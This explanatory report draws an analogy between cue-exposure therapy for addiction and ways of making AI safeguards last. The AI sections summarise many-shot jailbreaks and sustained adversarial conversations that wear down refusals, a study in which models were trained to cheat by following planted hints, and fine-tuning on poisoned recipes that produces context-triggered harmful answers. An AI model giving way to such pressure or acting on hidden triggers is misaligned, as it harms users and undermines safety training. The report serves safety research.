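# Exposure Training or Context Avoidance: What Addiction Research Suggests About Durable Model Safeguards

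## Exposure and avoidance in addiction treatment and in AI models

A person who has stopped drinking can practice facing a drink, with a therapist present, until the urge fades, or can stay out of bars. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a similar choice about inputs that lead a model to give harmful answers. They can train the model on those inputs until it responds safely, or keep the inputs out of the text it reads. Psychologists were treating drinkers with exposure as early as the 1970s, so addiction researchers have had several more decades to study which approach lasts.

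Everyday advice to drinkers tends to favor avoidance. The CDC, the US public health agency, suggests that people who want to cut down meet coworkers for lunch instead of happy hour and consider removing alcohol from their homes. Rethinking Drinking's *Self-help strategies for quitting drinking*, a page from the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, gives much the same advice to people who are quitting. For triggers they cannot avoid, it suggests remembering their reasons for quitting, talking to someone, or waiting for the urge to pass.

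A drinker will see other people drinking in public, as Monti and Rohsenow (1999) point out in *Coping-Skills Training and Cue-Exposure Therapy in the Treatment of Alcoholism*. *A randomized controlled study of exposure therapy as aftercare*, the plan for a Danish trial, says that avoiding exposure to alcohol is close to impossible in Denmark. Yet patients in standard talking therapy only discuss how they would handle a drink, without practicing with one in front of them.

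### Cues, contexts and extinction

Suppose a man drinks beer with friends at the same bar every Friday. The alcohol relaxes him, and each time he smells the beer just before he relaxes. After enough Fridays, the smell alone gives him an urge to drink. Psychologists call this conditioning. A stimulus that had no particular effect comes to produce one after being repeatedly paired with something that does. *Friend recollections, and a collection of collaborations with Nadia* lists friends, scents, music and the local bar among the many parts of the evening that can come to trigger the urge.

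The glass of beer is a cue, a specific stimulus that has come to prompt a response. The bar is the context, the surroundings in which the man meets the cue. The line between them is not sharp, since seeing the bar from across the street may also prompt an urge. Context can change how strongly a cue prompts a response, which matters for treatment. *Pavlovian-conditioned alcohol-seeking behavior in rats* reports that a signal for alcohol set off more alcohol seeking in a place where the rats had drunk before than in a familiar place where they never had.

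Now suppose a therapist hands the man a glass of his usual beer in a clinic, session after session, and he never drinks it. His urge weakens. This is extinction, the decline of a learned response when the reward stops following the cue or the action. Cue-exposure therapy tries to produce extinction by repeatedly exposing patients to drug cues while they abstain from the drug.

Monti and Rohsenow describe a typical session, in which the patient holds and smells the drink and rates the urge from 0 to 10. The urge usually peaks within one to five minutes. In the first session the patient keeps attending to the drink, and the urge generally falls within 15 minutes, which tends to surprise patients. In later sessions the patient uses a coping skill at the peak, such as thinking about the negative consequences of drinking. Then the patient imagines the real situations that have caused the most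 trouble and practices coping with those too.

Seeing a drink in a clinic is very different from being out on a Friday night. Thaysen-Petersen, Hammerum and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy of conventional and technology assisted cue exposure therapy*, distinguish simple cues, such as a bottle of the patient's preferred drink, from complex ones, such as a whole bar or restaurant. Of the 21 studies of conventional therapy they reviewed, 19 used simple cues. Therapists who want to use complex cues have mostly turned to screens and virtual reality.

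The distance between clinic and bar matters partly because extinction does not erase the original learning. Pavlov suggested that extinction is new learning, and *The Plasticity of Extinction* describes several decades of evidence for that view. Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, describe the result as a second memory that inhibits drug seeking and competes with the first. According to *Minding the Gap*, conditioned responses carry over easily to new places, while extinction often holds only where it took place. So the man may feel no urge when he holds a beer in the clinic and still feel a strong one in his old bar.

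### How a language model gets its safeguards

A language model is a network of simple connected units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network an immense amount of text, from which it learns broad patterns of language and fact. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text.

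Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on a smaller set of examples. They may show it good answers to imitate, and may also use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. Part of this training gives the model its safeguard, a tendency to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful behavior. Many products add a separate filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs without changing the model.

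After training, a model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again, so a conversation does not change them. The context, meaning all the text available to the model when it answers, changes from one reply to the next. It consists of the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and any documents, up to a limit called the context window. An exchange near the start of a conversation can therefore influence a much later reply, but its influence ends when the user opens a new session.

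Stored memory is the exception, because some AI agents, which are models with tools for carrying out tasks, save notes outside the network and bring some of them back into the context in later sessions. A harmful note can then outlast the conversation that produced it. But the note still affects the model only as text, and deleting it removes its effect on later sessions, whereas nobody can delete a drinker's memories.

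### What corresponds to what

In the comparison with addiction, harmful compliance (the model doing the harmful thing a prompt invites) corresponds to drinking, the old response. The safeguard corresponds to the later learning that holds that response back. A cue is the specific feature of the input that sets off the harmful behavior, and the context is all the surrounding text.

This mapping assumes that the old behavior still exists under the safeguard. If safety training erased it, research on relapse would have little to offer. An experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives the assumption some support. It compared safety training, which teaches a model to decline certain questions, with unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or behavior. When the experimenters fine-tuned the models again on text with sentence structures similar to the original material, the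 models with safety training recovered nearly all of the hidden information within a few steps, while the models with unlearning recovered less. But the experiment tested information, and a disposition to help with harmful requests may behave differently.

*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) lists the survival of extinguished behavior among animal traits that are hard to reconcile with how artificial neural networks learn. That judgment covers such networks in general, and fine-tuned language models may be a partial exception.

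In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints toward wrong answers. If the prompt claimed that a senior MIT researcher had chosen (E), for example, the model picked (E). Without a hint, it answered normally. To suppress the cheating, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 new questions that still contained hints but were paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. This resembles cue exposure with coping skills, in which the learner practices a different response while the cue is present. An avoidance approach would instead delete the hint before the model reads the question. The model would be unchanged, so it would cheat again the first time a hint got through.

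He and colleagues also tried something bolder. They took cheating answers that the model had already produced, cut them off partway, and rewarded the model for recovering from that point. Some British therapists have done something similar with drinkers. In one procedure that Monti and Rohsenow describe, patients had two drinks and then looked at a third while resisting it. (Monti and Rohsenow add that American programs do not consider it acceptable to give alcohol to alcoholic patients.)

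| Treatment in people | Nearest method for models | What the method changes |
|---|---|---|
| Facing a drink without drinking it | Adversarial training: training on inputs that make the safeguard fail | The weights |
| Resisting the next drink after a first one | Training the model to recover from a half-finished harmful answer | The weights |
| Staying away from bars and drinking companions | Context restriction: shortening, resetting or separating conversations | The text within a session |
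| Keeping no alcohol at home | Memory restriction: storing or retrieving less, or screening what comes back | The text that carries over between sessions |

Unlearning has no counterpart in the table because extinction leaves the drug memory in place. The machine-learning literature also already uses the phrase "exposure therapy" in a sense unrelated to safeguards. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) uses it to mean mixing some of the data from late in pre-training into the earlier phase.

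### Four tests of durability

He and colleagues count suppression as durable if the behavior does not return when the model is trained further. A comparison with addiction needs a wider definition, because people relapse for several reasons: they return to old surroundings, time passes, they have one drink, or they start drinking regularly again. For a model, durability can mean that the safeguard holds in a new context, over long use, after exposure to harmful examples, and after further training.

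A new context can expose a problem that ordinary safety checks miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a harmful answer when they told it that they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when they said that they were bored on a fishing trip.

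A drinker's urge can return after months of sobriety, but a model that sits idle for a year keeps the same weights. The test for a model is therefore the length of the conversation or task, not the time that passes. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), an artificial user kept pressing models that had at first refused harmful requests. Safety began to fall around the third or fourth level of the conversation and kept falling, more gradually, to a depth of 101. Earlier requests and unsafe replies stayed in the context and may have contributed to the decline, but the experiment does not separate their effect from that of the user's persistence.

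For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a first drink is exposure to harmful examples. If a prompt contains many examples of an assistant going along with harmful requests, the model becomes more likely to do the same. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that this effect grew with the number of examples, even in the more resistant models, and that one example of a safe answer, placed at the very end, partly counteracted it. The model's weights do not change in such a test, so any weakening of its safeguards happens within a single session.

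Further training does change the weights. He and colleagues use two versions of this test. The first retrains the model on the data that originally taught it to misbehave, which resembles a return to regular drinking. The second trains it on ordinary reasoning problems. The human parallel is weaker there, because studying an unrelated subject isn't expected to bring back a drinking habit. The second version also needs a comparison model. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that models trained to ignore misleading cues followed them more often after 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning. The original model, which never had the corrective training, also followed cues more often after the fine-tuning, so some of the apparent relapse was an effect of the extra training itself.

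### The missing experiment

The comparison with addiction is an analogy. A model has no body, withdrawal or craving, and a result about drinkers cannot by itself show that a training method will work. The best evidence would come from a study that applied each approach to a separate copy of the same model and ran the same four tests on both copies. Two targeted searches of preprints from June 2025 onward found no such study.

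The closest studies each cover only exposure or only avoidance. He et al. compare training methods with each other. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares ways of screening the memories that an agent retrieves, some of which exclude suspicious memories while others rewrite them, but it does not compare any of them with safety training. An experiment comparing the two approaches would not be hard to design. Researchers could take the cheating model, train one copy to ignore the hints, strip the hints from the prompts of another copy, and then let some hints through to both. Until someone does this, any comparison of exposure and avoidance in models has to combine results from different models, inputs and measures of failure.

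## Why extinguished drug seeking comes back

Extinction reduces drug seeking, at least for a while. In *Acquisition-Recruited and MOR-Expressing Striatal dMSNs Differentially Regulate Extinction and Cue-Induced Relapse* (2026), mice spent about eight weeks learning to press a lever for alcohol paired with a light and a tone. Some of the mice then had nine days of extinction. In a later relapse test with the light and tone, these mice sought alcohol less than those that had no extinction.

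But the extinguished response can come back after a change of place (which learning researchers call renewal), a dose of the drug (reinstatement), a wait (spontaneous recovery), or the return of the reward (reacquisition). Goode and Maren (2018), in *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models*, point out that addiction researchers often use "reinstatement" as an umbrella term, calling renewal "context-induced reinstatement". This report uses each term in its narrower sense.

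In most of the drug experiments, rats press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to get a drug. Except in studies of reacquisition, they get nothing for doing this in the final test. Researchers measure drug seeking by counting the presses or pokes the rats make anyway.

### Renewal: a change of place

In *Renewal of Drug Seeking by Contextual Cues After Prolonged Extinction in Rats*, Crombag and Shaham (2002) taught rats to press a lever for speedball, a mixture of heroin and cocaine that a pump delivered into a vein. A light above the lever came on with each dose. By the end of ten days of training, the rats were taking about 18 doses per two-hour session.

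The researchers used two kinds of chamber. One had a striped door, a white light, a running fan and the smell of Vicks VapoRub. The other had a clear door, a red light, no fan and a tray of dilute acetic acid. For each rat, A was the chamber it trained in and B was the other.

Extinction then lasted 20 days. Pressing the lever still switched on the light and the pump but delivered no drug, and the rats gradually pressed less. Thirteen of them went through extinction in B and then returned to A for a single test, where they pressed as much as they had before extinction. Twelve control rats, tested in the chamber where they had gone through extinction, pressed less than the rats that returned to A. Researchers call this return of drug seeking ABA renewal, and the letters stand for the places of training, extinction and testing.

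To check whether the rats were only reacting to the move, Crombag and Shaham put eight more through training and extinction in A and then moved them to B, an AAB design. These rats pressed no more than the controls. The experiment had no ABC group, with training, extinction and testing in three different places, so it can't show whether the ABA rats resumed because they had left B or because they were back in A.

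The rats that moved to B for extinction pressed about as much there as the rats that stayed in A. So drug seeking carried over to a new place at once, but extinction there did not carry back to A.

Other researchers have since found ABA renewal with heroin, cocaine, alcohol, nicotine and methamphetamine. In *Effects of Vivo Morpholino Knockdown of Lateral Hypothalamus Orexin/Hypocretin on Renewal*, Prasad and McNally (2014) found it in rats that had worked for beer. One chamber smelled of peppermint and the other of rose. They tested every rat in both chambers, and the rats responded more in the one where they had earned beer.

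*Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) notes that people usually stop taking a drug while they can still get it, to avoid the harm it does them. Some experiments therefore use punishment instead of extinction. In B the lever still delivers alcohol or cocaine, but some presses also shock the rat's feet. Rats that cut back in B because of the shocks start again when they return to A, so the effect of punishment also depends on place.

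### Why going back matters most

Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues compared all three designs directly in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (2020). One set of rats learned that a sound meant alcohol was about to arrive in a small port, and a separate set learned the same for sugar water. The researchers then stopped the deliveries and counted how often the rats still went to the port when they heard the sound. The table combines the alcohol and sugar results.

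| Design | Training | Extinction | Test | Rats that responded more in the test place than in the extinction place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | A | B | A | 19 of 23 |
| ABC | A | B | C | 15 of 23 |
| AAB | A | A | B | 6 of 23 |

ABC renewal was a quarter to a third the size of ABA renewal and just missed statistical significance. AAB renewal did not occur, and the alcohol-trained rats responded less in the new place than in the old one.

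The earlier studies that Khoo and colleagues list, most of them with food or sugar, show a similar order. All 15 that tested ABA renewal found it. Only five of the 11 that tested AAB renewal found it, and none of the three that used heroin, cocaine or both did. All nine that tested ABC renewal with food or sugar found it, but the one that also tested alcohol did not find it with alcohol.

The most likely reason is that only the ABA design returns the animal to the place where it used to get the drug. The animal has learned to associate that place with the drug, and extinction somewhere else doesn't weaken the association. An ABC test also takes the animal out of the extinction context, but puts it in a place it has not learned to associate with the drug. In an AAB design, extinction happens in A, so it can weaken what the animal learned about A as well as about the cue.

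That explanation may be incomplete. *Pavlovian-conditioned alcohol-seeking behavior in rats* describes an attempt to extinguish the place's own association with alcohol. Rats spent eight sessions in the place where they had previously received alcohol, with no alcohol and no cues. When the cue came back, they responded to it as strongly as rats that had spent those sessions elsewhere. The experiment was small, but the response should have weakened if the place's association with alcohol had simply added to the cue's. The place may instead act as what learning researchers call an occasion setter, a signal of what the cue means there. Crombag and Shaham considered the same explanation for their own result.

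### Reinstatement: a dose of the drug

Reinstatement does not require a change of place. In *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) describe rats that learned to work for cocaine injections and then stopped during extinction. After a single cocaine injection, the rats started responding again. The paper compares this to a former smoker who has one cigarette and is soon chain smoking.

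In these tests, the animal gets the dose whatever it does. *A novel UCS memory retrieval-extinction procedure to inhibit relapse to drug seeking* uses a typical design. Rats first learn to poke their noses into a hole for cocaine. After extinction, the researchers inject them on four days, once with salt water and three times with different doses of cocaine, and count the pokes that follow. The salt water injection shows how much of any renewed poking comes from the handling and the needle.

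In fear experiments, rats learn that a sound precedes an electric shock. Extra shocks after extinction bring the fear back, and more of it returns if the rats receive those shocks in the place where they will be tested.

### Spontaneous recovery: a wait

Spontaneous recovery was the first of these effects to be noticed. Pavlov's dogs learned that meat powder followed the sound of a metronome, and they began to salivate at the sound. Pavlov then ran the metronome without giving them powder until they stopped salivating. After a break of minutes or hours, the metronome made the dogs salivate again, though nothing else had changed.

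Later experiments tested longer waits. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, describe one in which rats learned to fear a signal for shock and then lost the fear through extinction, all in the same place. They went back to their home cages for anywhere from no time to 14 days. The longer they had waited, the more fear they showed at the test. (This is a different effect from the growth of craving in animals that simply go without a drug, which can happen with no extinction at all.)

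Recovery tends to weaken with repeated extinction, but slowly. Anselme and Güntürkün cite rats that still showed some recovery after more than a hundred rounds of extinction. They argue that this behavior is sensible outside the laboratory. A bumblebee that has emptied a flower does well to leave and come back later, when the flower may have refilled with nectar.

### Reacquisition: the reward returns

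In reacquisition, the animal can again work for the drug, as it did at the start. Perry and McNally, in *Naloxone prevents the rapid reacquisition but not acquisition of alcohol seeking*, trained rats to respond for alcoholic beer, extinguished the response and then let them earn beer again. At that point they also began training rats that had never worked for beer. The experienced rats relearned quickly. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, prevented this but did not prevent the new rats from learning. So relearning appears to be more than a faster version of first learning.

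Extinction did little to slow relearning in an alcohol study described by Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues. The study compared rats with and without earlier extinction once alcohol was available again. Early in the session, the rats that had gone through extinction responded less, but the two groups ended with similar totals. A longer course of extinction delayed the first response slightly, but the delay was not statistically significant. The rats resumed responding in every context, though they started sooner where they had originally got the alcohol.

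Extinction did have one lasting effect. The researchers also raised the number of responses required for each reward until the rats gave up, and rats that had gone through extinction gave up sooner than rats that had not. But both groups worked harder for alcohol than they had when they first learned to get it.

In a follow-up study, a cue that the rats had encountered during extinction reduced renewal when it was used as a reminder. It did not reduce reacquisition once responding produced alcohol again, whether or not the rats' own responses turned the cue on. So in these rats, extinction and its reminders did more to reduce alcohol seeking than to limit drinking once the rats could obtain alcohol again.

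### Bouton's account

All four returns fit the view that extinction adds new learning and leaves the old in place. In *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning*, Bouton (2002) explains that after training, the cue means the drug is coming. After extinction, it also means the drug isn't coming, and the animal keeps both meanings. The cue is now ambiguous, and the current context determines which meaning the animal retrieves, just as the shout "Fire!" means one thing in a movie theater and another in a shooting gallery.

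Anselme and Güntürkün describe a possible reason why extinction depends more on context than the original learning does. While a cue reliably brings a reward, an animal has little need to notice its surroundings. When the reward stops coming, the animal searches its surroundings for an explanation, and so learns about the context just as extinction begins.

Bouton uses "context" to include more than rooms and smells. The state that a drug produces in the body can be a context, which may help explain why one dose revives the old response. Time can be one too, so two weeks after extinction the animal is in a different context, much as if it had moved to another chamber.

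Bouton doesn't conclude that treatment is hopeless. Therapists should assume that the old learning is always available, he writes, and look for ways to make the newer learning come to mind everywhere. (The next section covers attempts to do this with patients.)

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Bouton's account is verbal, so it doesn't say how much of a response should return in a given place. A rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 makes it possible to calculate this. It gives every stimulus, including the place, a strength. After each trial, the strength of every stimulus that was present changes as follows:

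change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − sum of the strengths of all stimuli present)

The outcome is 1 if the drug arrives and 0 if it does not. The sum of the strengths is the animal's prediction, so the part in parentheses is the prediction error. Learning stops when the error reaches zero.

Suppose a rat meets a cue in place A and receives the drug. The cue and A both start at 0 and have a learning rate of 0.2. On the first trial the error is 1, so each rises to 0.2. The prediction is now 0.4, so the error on the second trial is 0.6 and each rises by another 0.12, to 0.32. This continues until the prediction reaches 1, with the cue and A each at 0.5.

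Extinction now takes place in B. The cue is still at 0.5 and B starts at 0, so the rat predicts 0.5 and gets nothing. On the first trial the cue falls to 0.4 and B falls to −0.1. Both keep falling until the prediction is 0, with the cue at 0.25 and B at −0.25.

The rat has stopped responding in B, but the cue has kept half of its strength, or 0.25. B has become a safety signal that cancels this remainder, so the prediction is now correct and more trials in B change nothing. If the cue then appears in a new place with a strength of 0, the prediction is 0.25. In A, which still has its original strength of 0.5, the prediction is 0.75. The example therefore reproduces both ABC and ABA renewal, with ABA renewal three times as large.

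More extinction in another place, C, weakens the cue further. The cue starts there with a value of 0.25, and B is not present to cancel it, so there is an error again. Learning stops when the cue reaches 0.125 and C reaches −0.125.

| Where the cue appears | Prediction after training in A | After extinction in B | After further extinction in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0 | Below 0 |
| A new place | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
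| A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

Adding a second extinction context halves the response in a new place but reduces the response in A by only a sixth. With more contexts, the response in new places would fall close to 0, but the response in A would never fall below 0.5, because A's own strength changes only when the rat is in A. Varying the extinction context therefore helps more in new places than in the original one.

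A fear experiment supports the claim about new places. Animals that went through extinction in three contexts showed less fear in a new context than animals that went through it in only one.

The rule also accounts for reinstatement. Suppose the rat receives a free dose in B while the cue is absent. It predicted −0.25 and got 1, so the error is 1.25, and B rises by 0.25 to 0. B no longer cancels the cue, which now produces a prediction of 0.25 there. A free dose elsewhere would leave B's safety signal intact, which fits the finding that reinstatement depends on where the dose or shock occurs.

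### Where the simple rule fails

The example differs from the speedball experiment in one detail. In the example, responding should halve as soon as a trained rat moves from A to B, but Crombag and Shaham's rats pressed about as much in B as in A. Half of the total strength is probably too much to assign to A.

It also predicts no AAB renewal. Extinction in A reduces both the cue and A from 0.5 to 0, so the cue has no strength left to produce a response elsewhere. That agrees with the speedball rats, but not with the five studies that found AAB renewal. Paskewitz and colleagues get a weak version of the effect by including the time between trials, when the animal is in A and no reward comes. This lowers A's share of the strength during training. If training left the cue at 0.8 and A at 0.2, for example, extinction in A would leave the cue at 0.3 and A at −0.3, and the cue's remaining strength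 would bring the response back in a new place.

Spontaneous recovery is harder to explain. In the model, strengths change only on trials, so a rat's response should be the same after two weeks in its home cage. Paskewitz and colleagues suggest that negative strengths fade with time while positive ones last. If B's −0.25 faded to −0.1, the response in B would recover to 0.15. Independent evidence supports such fading. In one experiment, animals learned that one signal meant shock and another meant safety. After 35 days, the danger signal frightened them as much as it had after one day, but the safety signal no longer calmed them.

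Even this revised explanation is incomplete. Spontaneous recovery also occurs when an animal undergoes extinction with two cues at different times and then encounters both in the same test. A fading safety signal in the background would affect both cues equally, so it cannot explain a difference in their recovery.

In another experiment on renewal, rats went through extinction with one cue in one place and a second cue in another. When the researchers swapped the places, the fear returned. Both places should have been equally good safety signals, so the rats must have learned something about particular combinations of cue and place. This fits Bouton's idea that context determines which meaning of a cue applies. Researchers can also account for the result with the Rescorla-Wagner rule by treating combinations as extra stimuli, but the rule then predicts faster extinction after a move to a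 new place, and the evidence for that is mixed.

### Inferring that the situation has changed

In latent-cause models, the learner assumes that a hidden state of the world, the latent cause, produces what it observes, and it groups experiences that seem to share a cause. When a reliable cue suddenly stops bringing the drug, the learner can either revise its beliefs about the old situation or decide that it is in a new one. If it decides that the situation is new, it applies what it learns during extinction to the new situation, and the old memory stays unchanged.

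The response then depends on which situation the learner thinks it is in. Suppose a rat expects a drug value of 1 in the old situation and 0 in the new one. If it is 95% sure that it is still in the new situation, it expects 0.05 and barely responds. If something lowers its confidence to 70%, it expects 0.3, although it has learned nothing more about the drug.

This allows for AAB renewal, because the change from reward to no reward can be enough for the learner to infer a new situation, even if the room stays the same. When the animal is later put in another room, it has less reason to think that the extinction situation still applies. Explaining spontaneous recovery requires one more assumption, that situations tend to last for a while but not forever. The drug is probably still unavailable an hour after extinction, but it may be available again a month later.

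The same idea suggests that extinction could last if conditions changed so gradually that the learner never inferred a new situation. In a fear experiment, researchers paired the signal with a shock on some of the early extinction trials and then phased the shocks out. This reduced spontaneous recovery 30 days later, compared with ordinary extinction. Adding the shocks late in extinction did not help. On a latent-cause reading, the animals on the gradual schedule kept revising the original memory instead of forming a new one.

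But Paskewitz and colleagues can reproduce the result without latent causes. In their model, occasional early shocks keep the animal's attention on the signal, so the signal loses more of its association with shock and the place becomes less associated with safety. Latent-cause models have trouble with blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if a familiar one already predicts the outcome. The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains blocking easily, since there is no prediction error left to learn from. Neither approach explains all the evidence, and researchers have not yet run many of the simulations needed for a fair comparison.

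Renewal can also arise without anyone building it in. Anselme and Güntürkün describe a simulation in which a deep neural network controlled an animal roaming a platform. The animal learned a task in one context, went through extinction in another and then returned to the first. The old behavior came back, even though the network had no explicit information that the context had changed. This happened only with experience replay, a method in which the network keeps learning from stored records of its past experiences.

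## What trials of cue-exposure therapy found

On average, patients who go through cue-exposure therapy do only slightly better than patients who get another treatment. In the older trials, the results look better for alcohol than for smoking. They also look better when the cues are presented on screens or in virtual reality than when patients are exposed to a real drink. But most of the trials are small and open to bias. In one trial with heroin users, the exposure group relapsed about three times as often as the comparison group.

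### A course of treatment

*Applying extinction research and theory to cue-exposure addiction treatments* (Conklin and Tiffany, 2002) reviewed 18 studies of exposure treatment for alcohol, nicotine, opiates and cocaine. In 15 of them, patients faced real cues by smelling a drink, lighting a cigarette, preparing a syringe or going back to a place where they had used drugs. Other cues were photographs, videos, sound recordings and imagined scenes. Courses ranged from 2 to 35 sessions. Most sessions lasted 40 to 90 minutes, including 10 to 60 minutes of exposure. Thaysen-Petersen and colleagues reviewed 44 trials, both older and more recent, which averaged about nine sessions of just under an hour over five weeks.

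Therapists used one of three rules to decide when to take a cue away. Some set a fixed time, such as three minutes of smelling a glass of alcohol. Some waited until the patient had finished an action, such as preparing a heroin syringe. Others waited until the patient's urge had dropped to half its peak. Only this last rule ensures that the urge has fallen before the therapist removes the cue.

Some therapists only wait for the craving to fade, while others also teach coping skills. *A Mobile Phone App Featuring Cue Exposure Therapy As Aftercare for Alcohol* (Mellentin, Nielsen and colleagues, 2019) describes teaching four skills: waiting out the craving, thinking about the bad consequences of drinking, thinking about the good consequences of staying sober, and eating or drinking something else.

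In 29 of the 44 trials, patients received exposure on top of their usual treatment, and most comparison groups got some treatment too. So the trials mostly test whether exposure adds anything to other care, which is harder to show than a benefit over no care.

### The 2002 meta-analysis

Only nine of the 18 studies Conklin and Tiffany reviewed had both a comparison group and a follow-up that measured drug use in each group. For each of the nine, they calculated an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

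The combined effect was 0.087, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.28. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.087 means a randomly chosen exposure patient would do better than a randomly chosen comparison patient about 52 times in 100. The interval includes zero, and even its upper end is a fairly small effect, so a moderate average benefit is unlikely.

The nine results varied widely around the average, by more than chance alone would readily explain. All four alcohol trials favored exposure, three of them with effects between 0.54 and 0.73. The one opiate trial found an effect of 0.08. All four smoking trials favored the comparison group, with effects from −0.03 to −0.52. Nine trials are too few to work out why the results differed.

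The reason may be continued use during treatment rather than the drug itself, since smokers were the patients least likely to be abstinent during treatment. In one smoking trial, the researchers never specifically told participants to quit, and several smoked throughout. A smoker who resists a cigarette in the clinic but smokes one on the way home is relearning the response the session was meant to extinguish.

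### Seven alcohol trials

The alcohol results were good enough to justify a separate analysis. *Cue exposure therapy for the treatment of alcohol use disorders* (Mellentin, Skøt and colleagues, 2017) combined the four alcohol trials from the 2002 analysis with three others, totaling 447 participants. Negative numbers in the table favor exposure.

| Outcome | Follow-up | Trials | Effect size | 95% interval |
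|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking days | 6 months | 5 | −0.21 | −0.48 to 0.06 |
| Drinks per day | 6 months | 6 | −0.16 | −0.52 to 0.19 |
| Days of heavy drinking | 6 months | 2 | 0.02 | −0.38 to 0.41 |
| Total drinking score | 6 months | 2 | −0.21 | −0.78 to 0.37 |
| Time until relapse | 6 months | 1 | −0.68 | −1.40 to 0.04 |
| Drinks per day | 12 months | 1 | −0.22 | −0.64 to 0.21 |

Every interval includes zero. Cue exposure had no effect on drinking days or drinks per day at three months, so any real benefit may take time to appear, but only one trial followed patients for a year. All seven trials had a high risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality.

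The effects are smaller than in 2002 partly because the three added trials all compared exposure with cognitive behavioral therapy, a talking therapy in which patients identify the situations that lead them to drink and plan how to cope with them. That therapy is one of the better-supported treatments for alcohol problems, so it was harder for exposure to show an advantage.

### Do coping skills add anything?

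The best results in the 2017 analysis came from two trials that combined exposure with coping skills. Their effect on drinks per day was −0.50, a moderate benefit. In four trials that the analysis classed as exposure without these skills, the effect was 0.01.

However, the two trials with coping skills compared exposure with relaxation, meditation or daily contact with staff, while the other four compared it with cognitive behavioral therapy. The advantage could therefore come from the coping skills, the weaker comparison, or both, and the reviewers acknowledge they cannot separate these.

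In the same two trials, exposure reduced drinking, but it did not reduce craving in response to alcohol cues any more than the comparison treatment did. If the benefit is real, the patients may have learned a useful skill without losing the urge to drink.

The 2019 Danish trial by Mellentin, Nielsen and colleagues, whose plan the first section mentioned, is a better test. The researchers recruited 164 patients who had just finished three months of treatment that included cognitive behavioral therapy. One group then had four sessions of exposure with coping skills, a second did the same exercises with a phone app that showed videos of drinks, and a third had the usual single follow-up session. Six months later, the groups did not differ in drinking or craving. The exposure patients used their coping skills more at the end of aftercare, but not at the last follow-up. Across all three groups,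 the estimated share of abstinent patients fell from 71% to 44%.

The trial had some weaknesses. Most patients were already abstinent and had little craving to extinguish. The app's videos raised their urges by a median of only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale, and only 22 of the 54 app patients completed at least four sessions. The trial also fell short of the 300 participants the researchers had hoped for. Still, they reached 93% of the patients at follow-up, far more than most trials in this field, and found no sign that practicing with a drink present worked better than talking about it.

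### What the 2025 review counted

Thaysen-Petersen and colleagues searched up to June 2024 for trials of exposure for any drug. They found 44, of which 35 were randomized. Exposure reduced craving more than the comparison treatment did in 11 of 27 trials (41%), and reduced drug use more in 13 of 23 (57%). In two trials, drug use fell more in the comparison group.

The 57% figure is the share of trials that found a statistically significant difference. It is not the share of patients for whom exposure works, and it doesn't show that exposure works more often than not, because significance depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the effect. If two trials both find a moderate effect of 0.5, the result is not significant with 15 patients in each group but is significant with 100. Counting significant results would give one failure and one success, although exposure worked equally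 well in both trials. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group could count as a success with an effect of only 0.1.

The reviewers also counted patients instead of trials and got similar results, but neither count measures how large the benefits were. No trial reported an effect size for craving against a comparison treatment, and only one reported an effect size for drug use, which was small. The reviewers decided against a meta-analysis because the treatments and comparisons differed too much.

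The choice of comparison treatment matters here too. Trials that favored exposure usually compared it with a treatment that had little evidence behind it, while those that found no difference often compared it with cognitive behavioral therapy or something similar. Of the seven trials that compared exposure directly with cognitive behavioral therapy, five found no difference and two favored exposure.

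Only two of the 44 trials had a low risk of bias, and neither favored exposure. One was the Danish aftercare trial. In the other, by Geisel and colleagues (2016), patients with alcohol problems looked at pictures of their favorite drinks, while a control group looked at pictures of a cleaning product. Craving fell more in the control group.

### Screens and virtual reality

Just over half of the trials used technology to present the cues, mostly virtual reality. These trials had the better record.

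| Trials in which exposure did significantly better | Conventional | With technology |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | 2 of 12 | 9 of 15 |
| Drug use | 5 of 13 | 8 of 10 |

A likely explanation is that most of the trials with technology used complex cues, such as a whole bar. But the trials also differed in their patients, drugs and comparison treatments. Only the Danish trial compared the two methods directly. It found no difference, and its app showed drinks instead of whole scenes. None of the 44 trials compared simple cues with complex ones.

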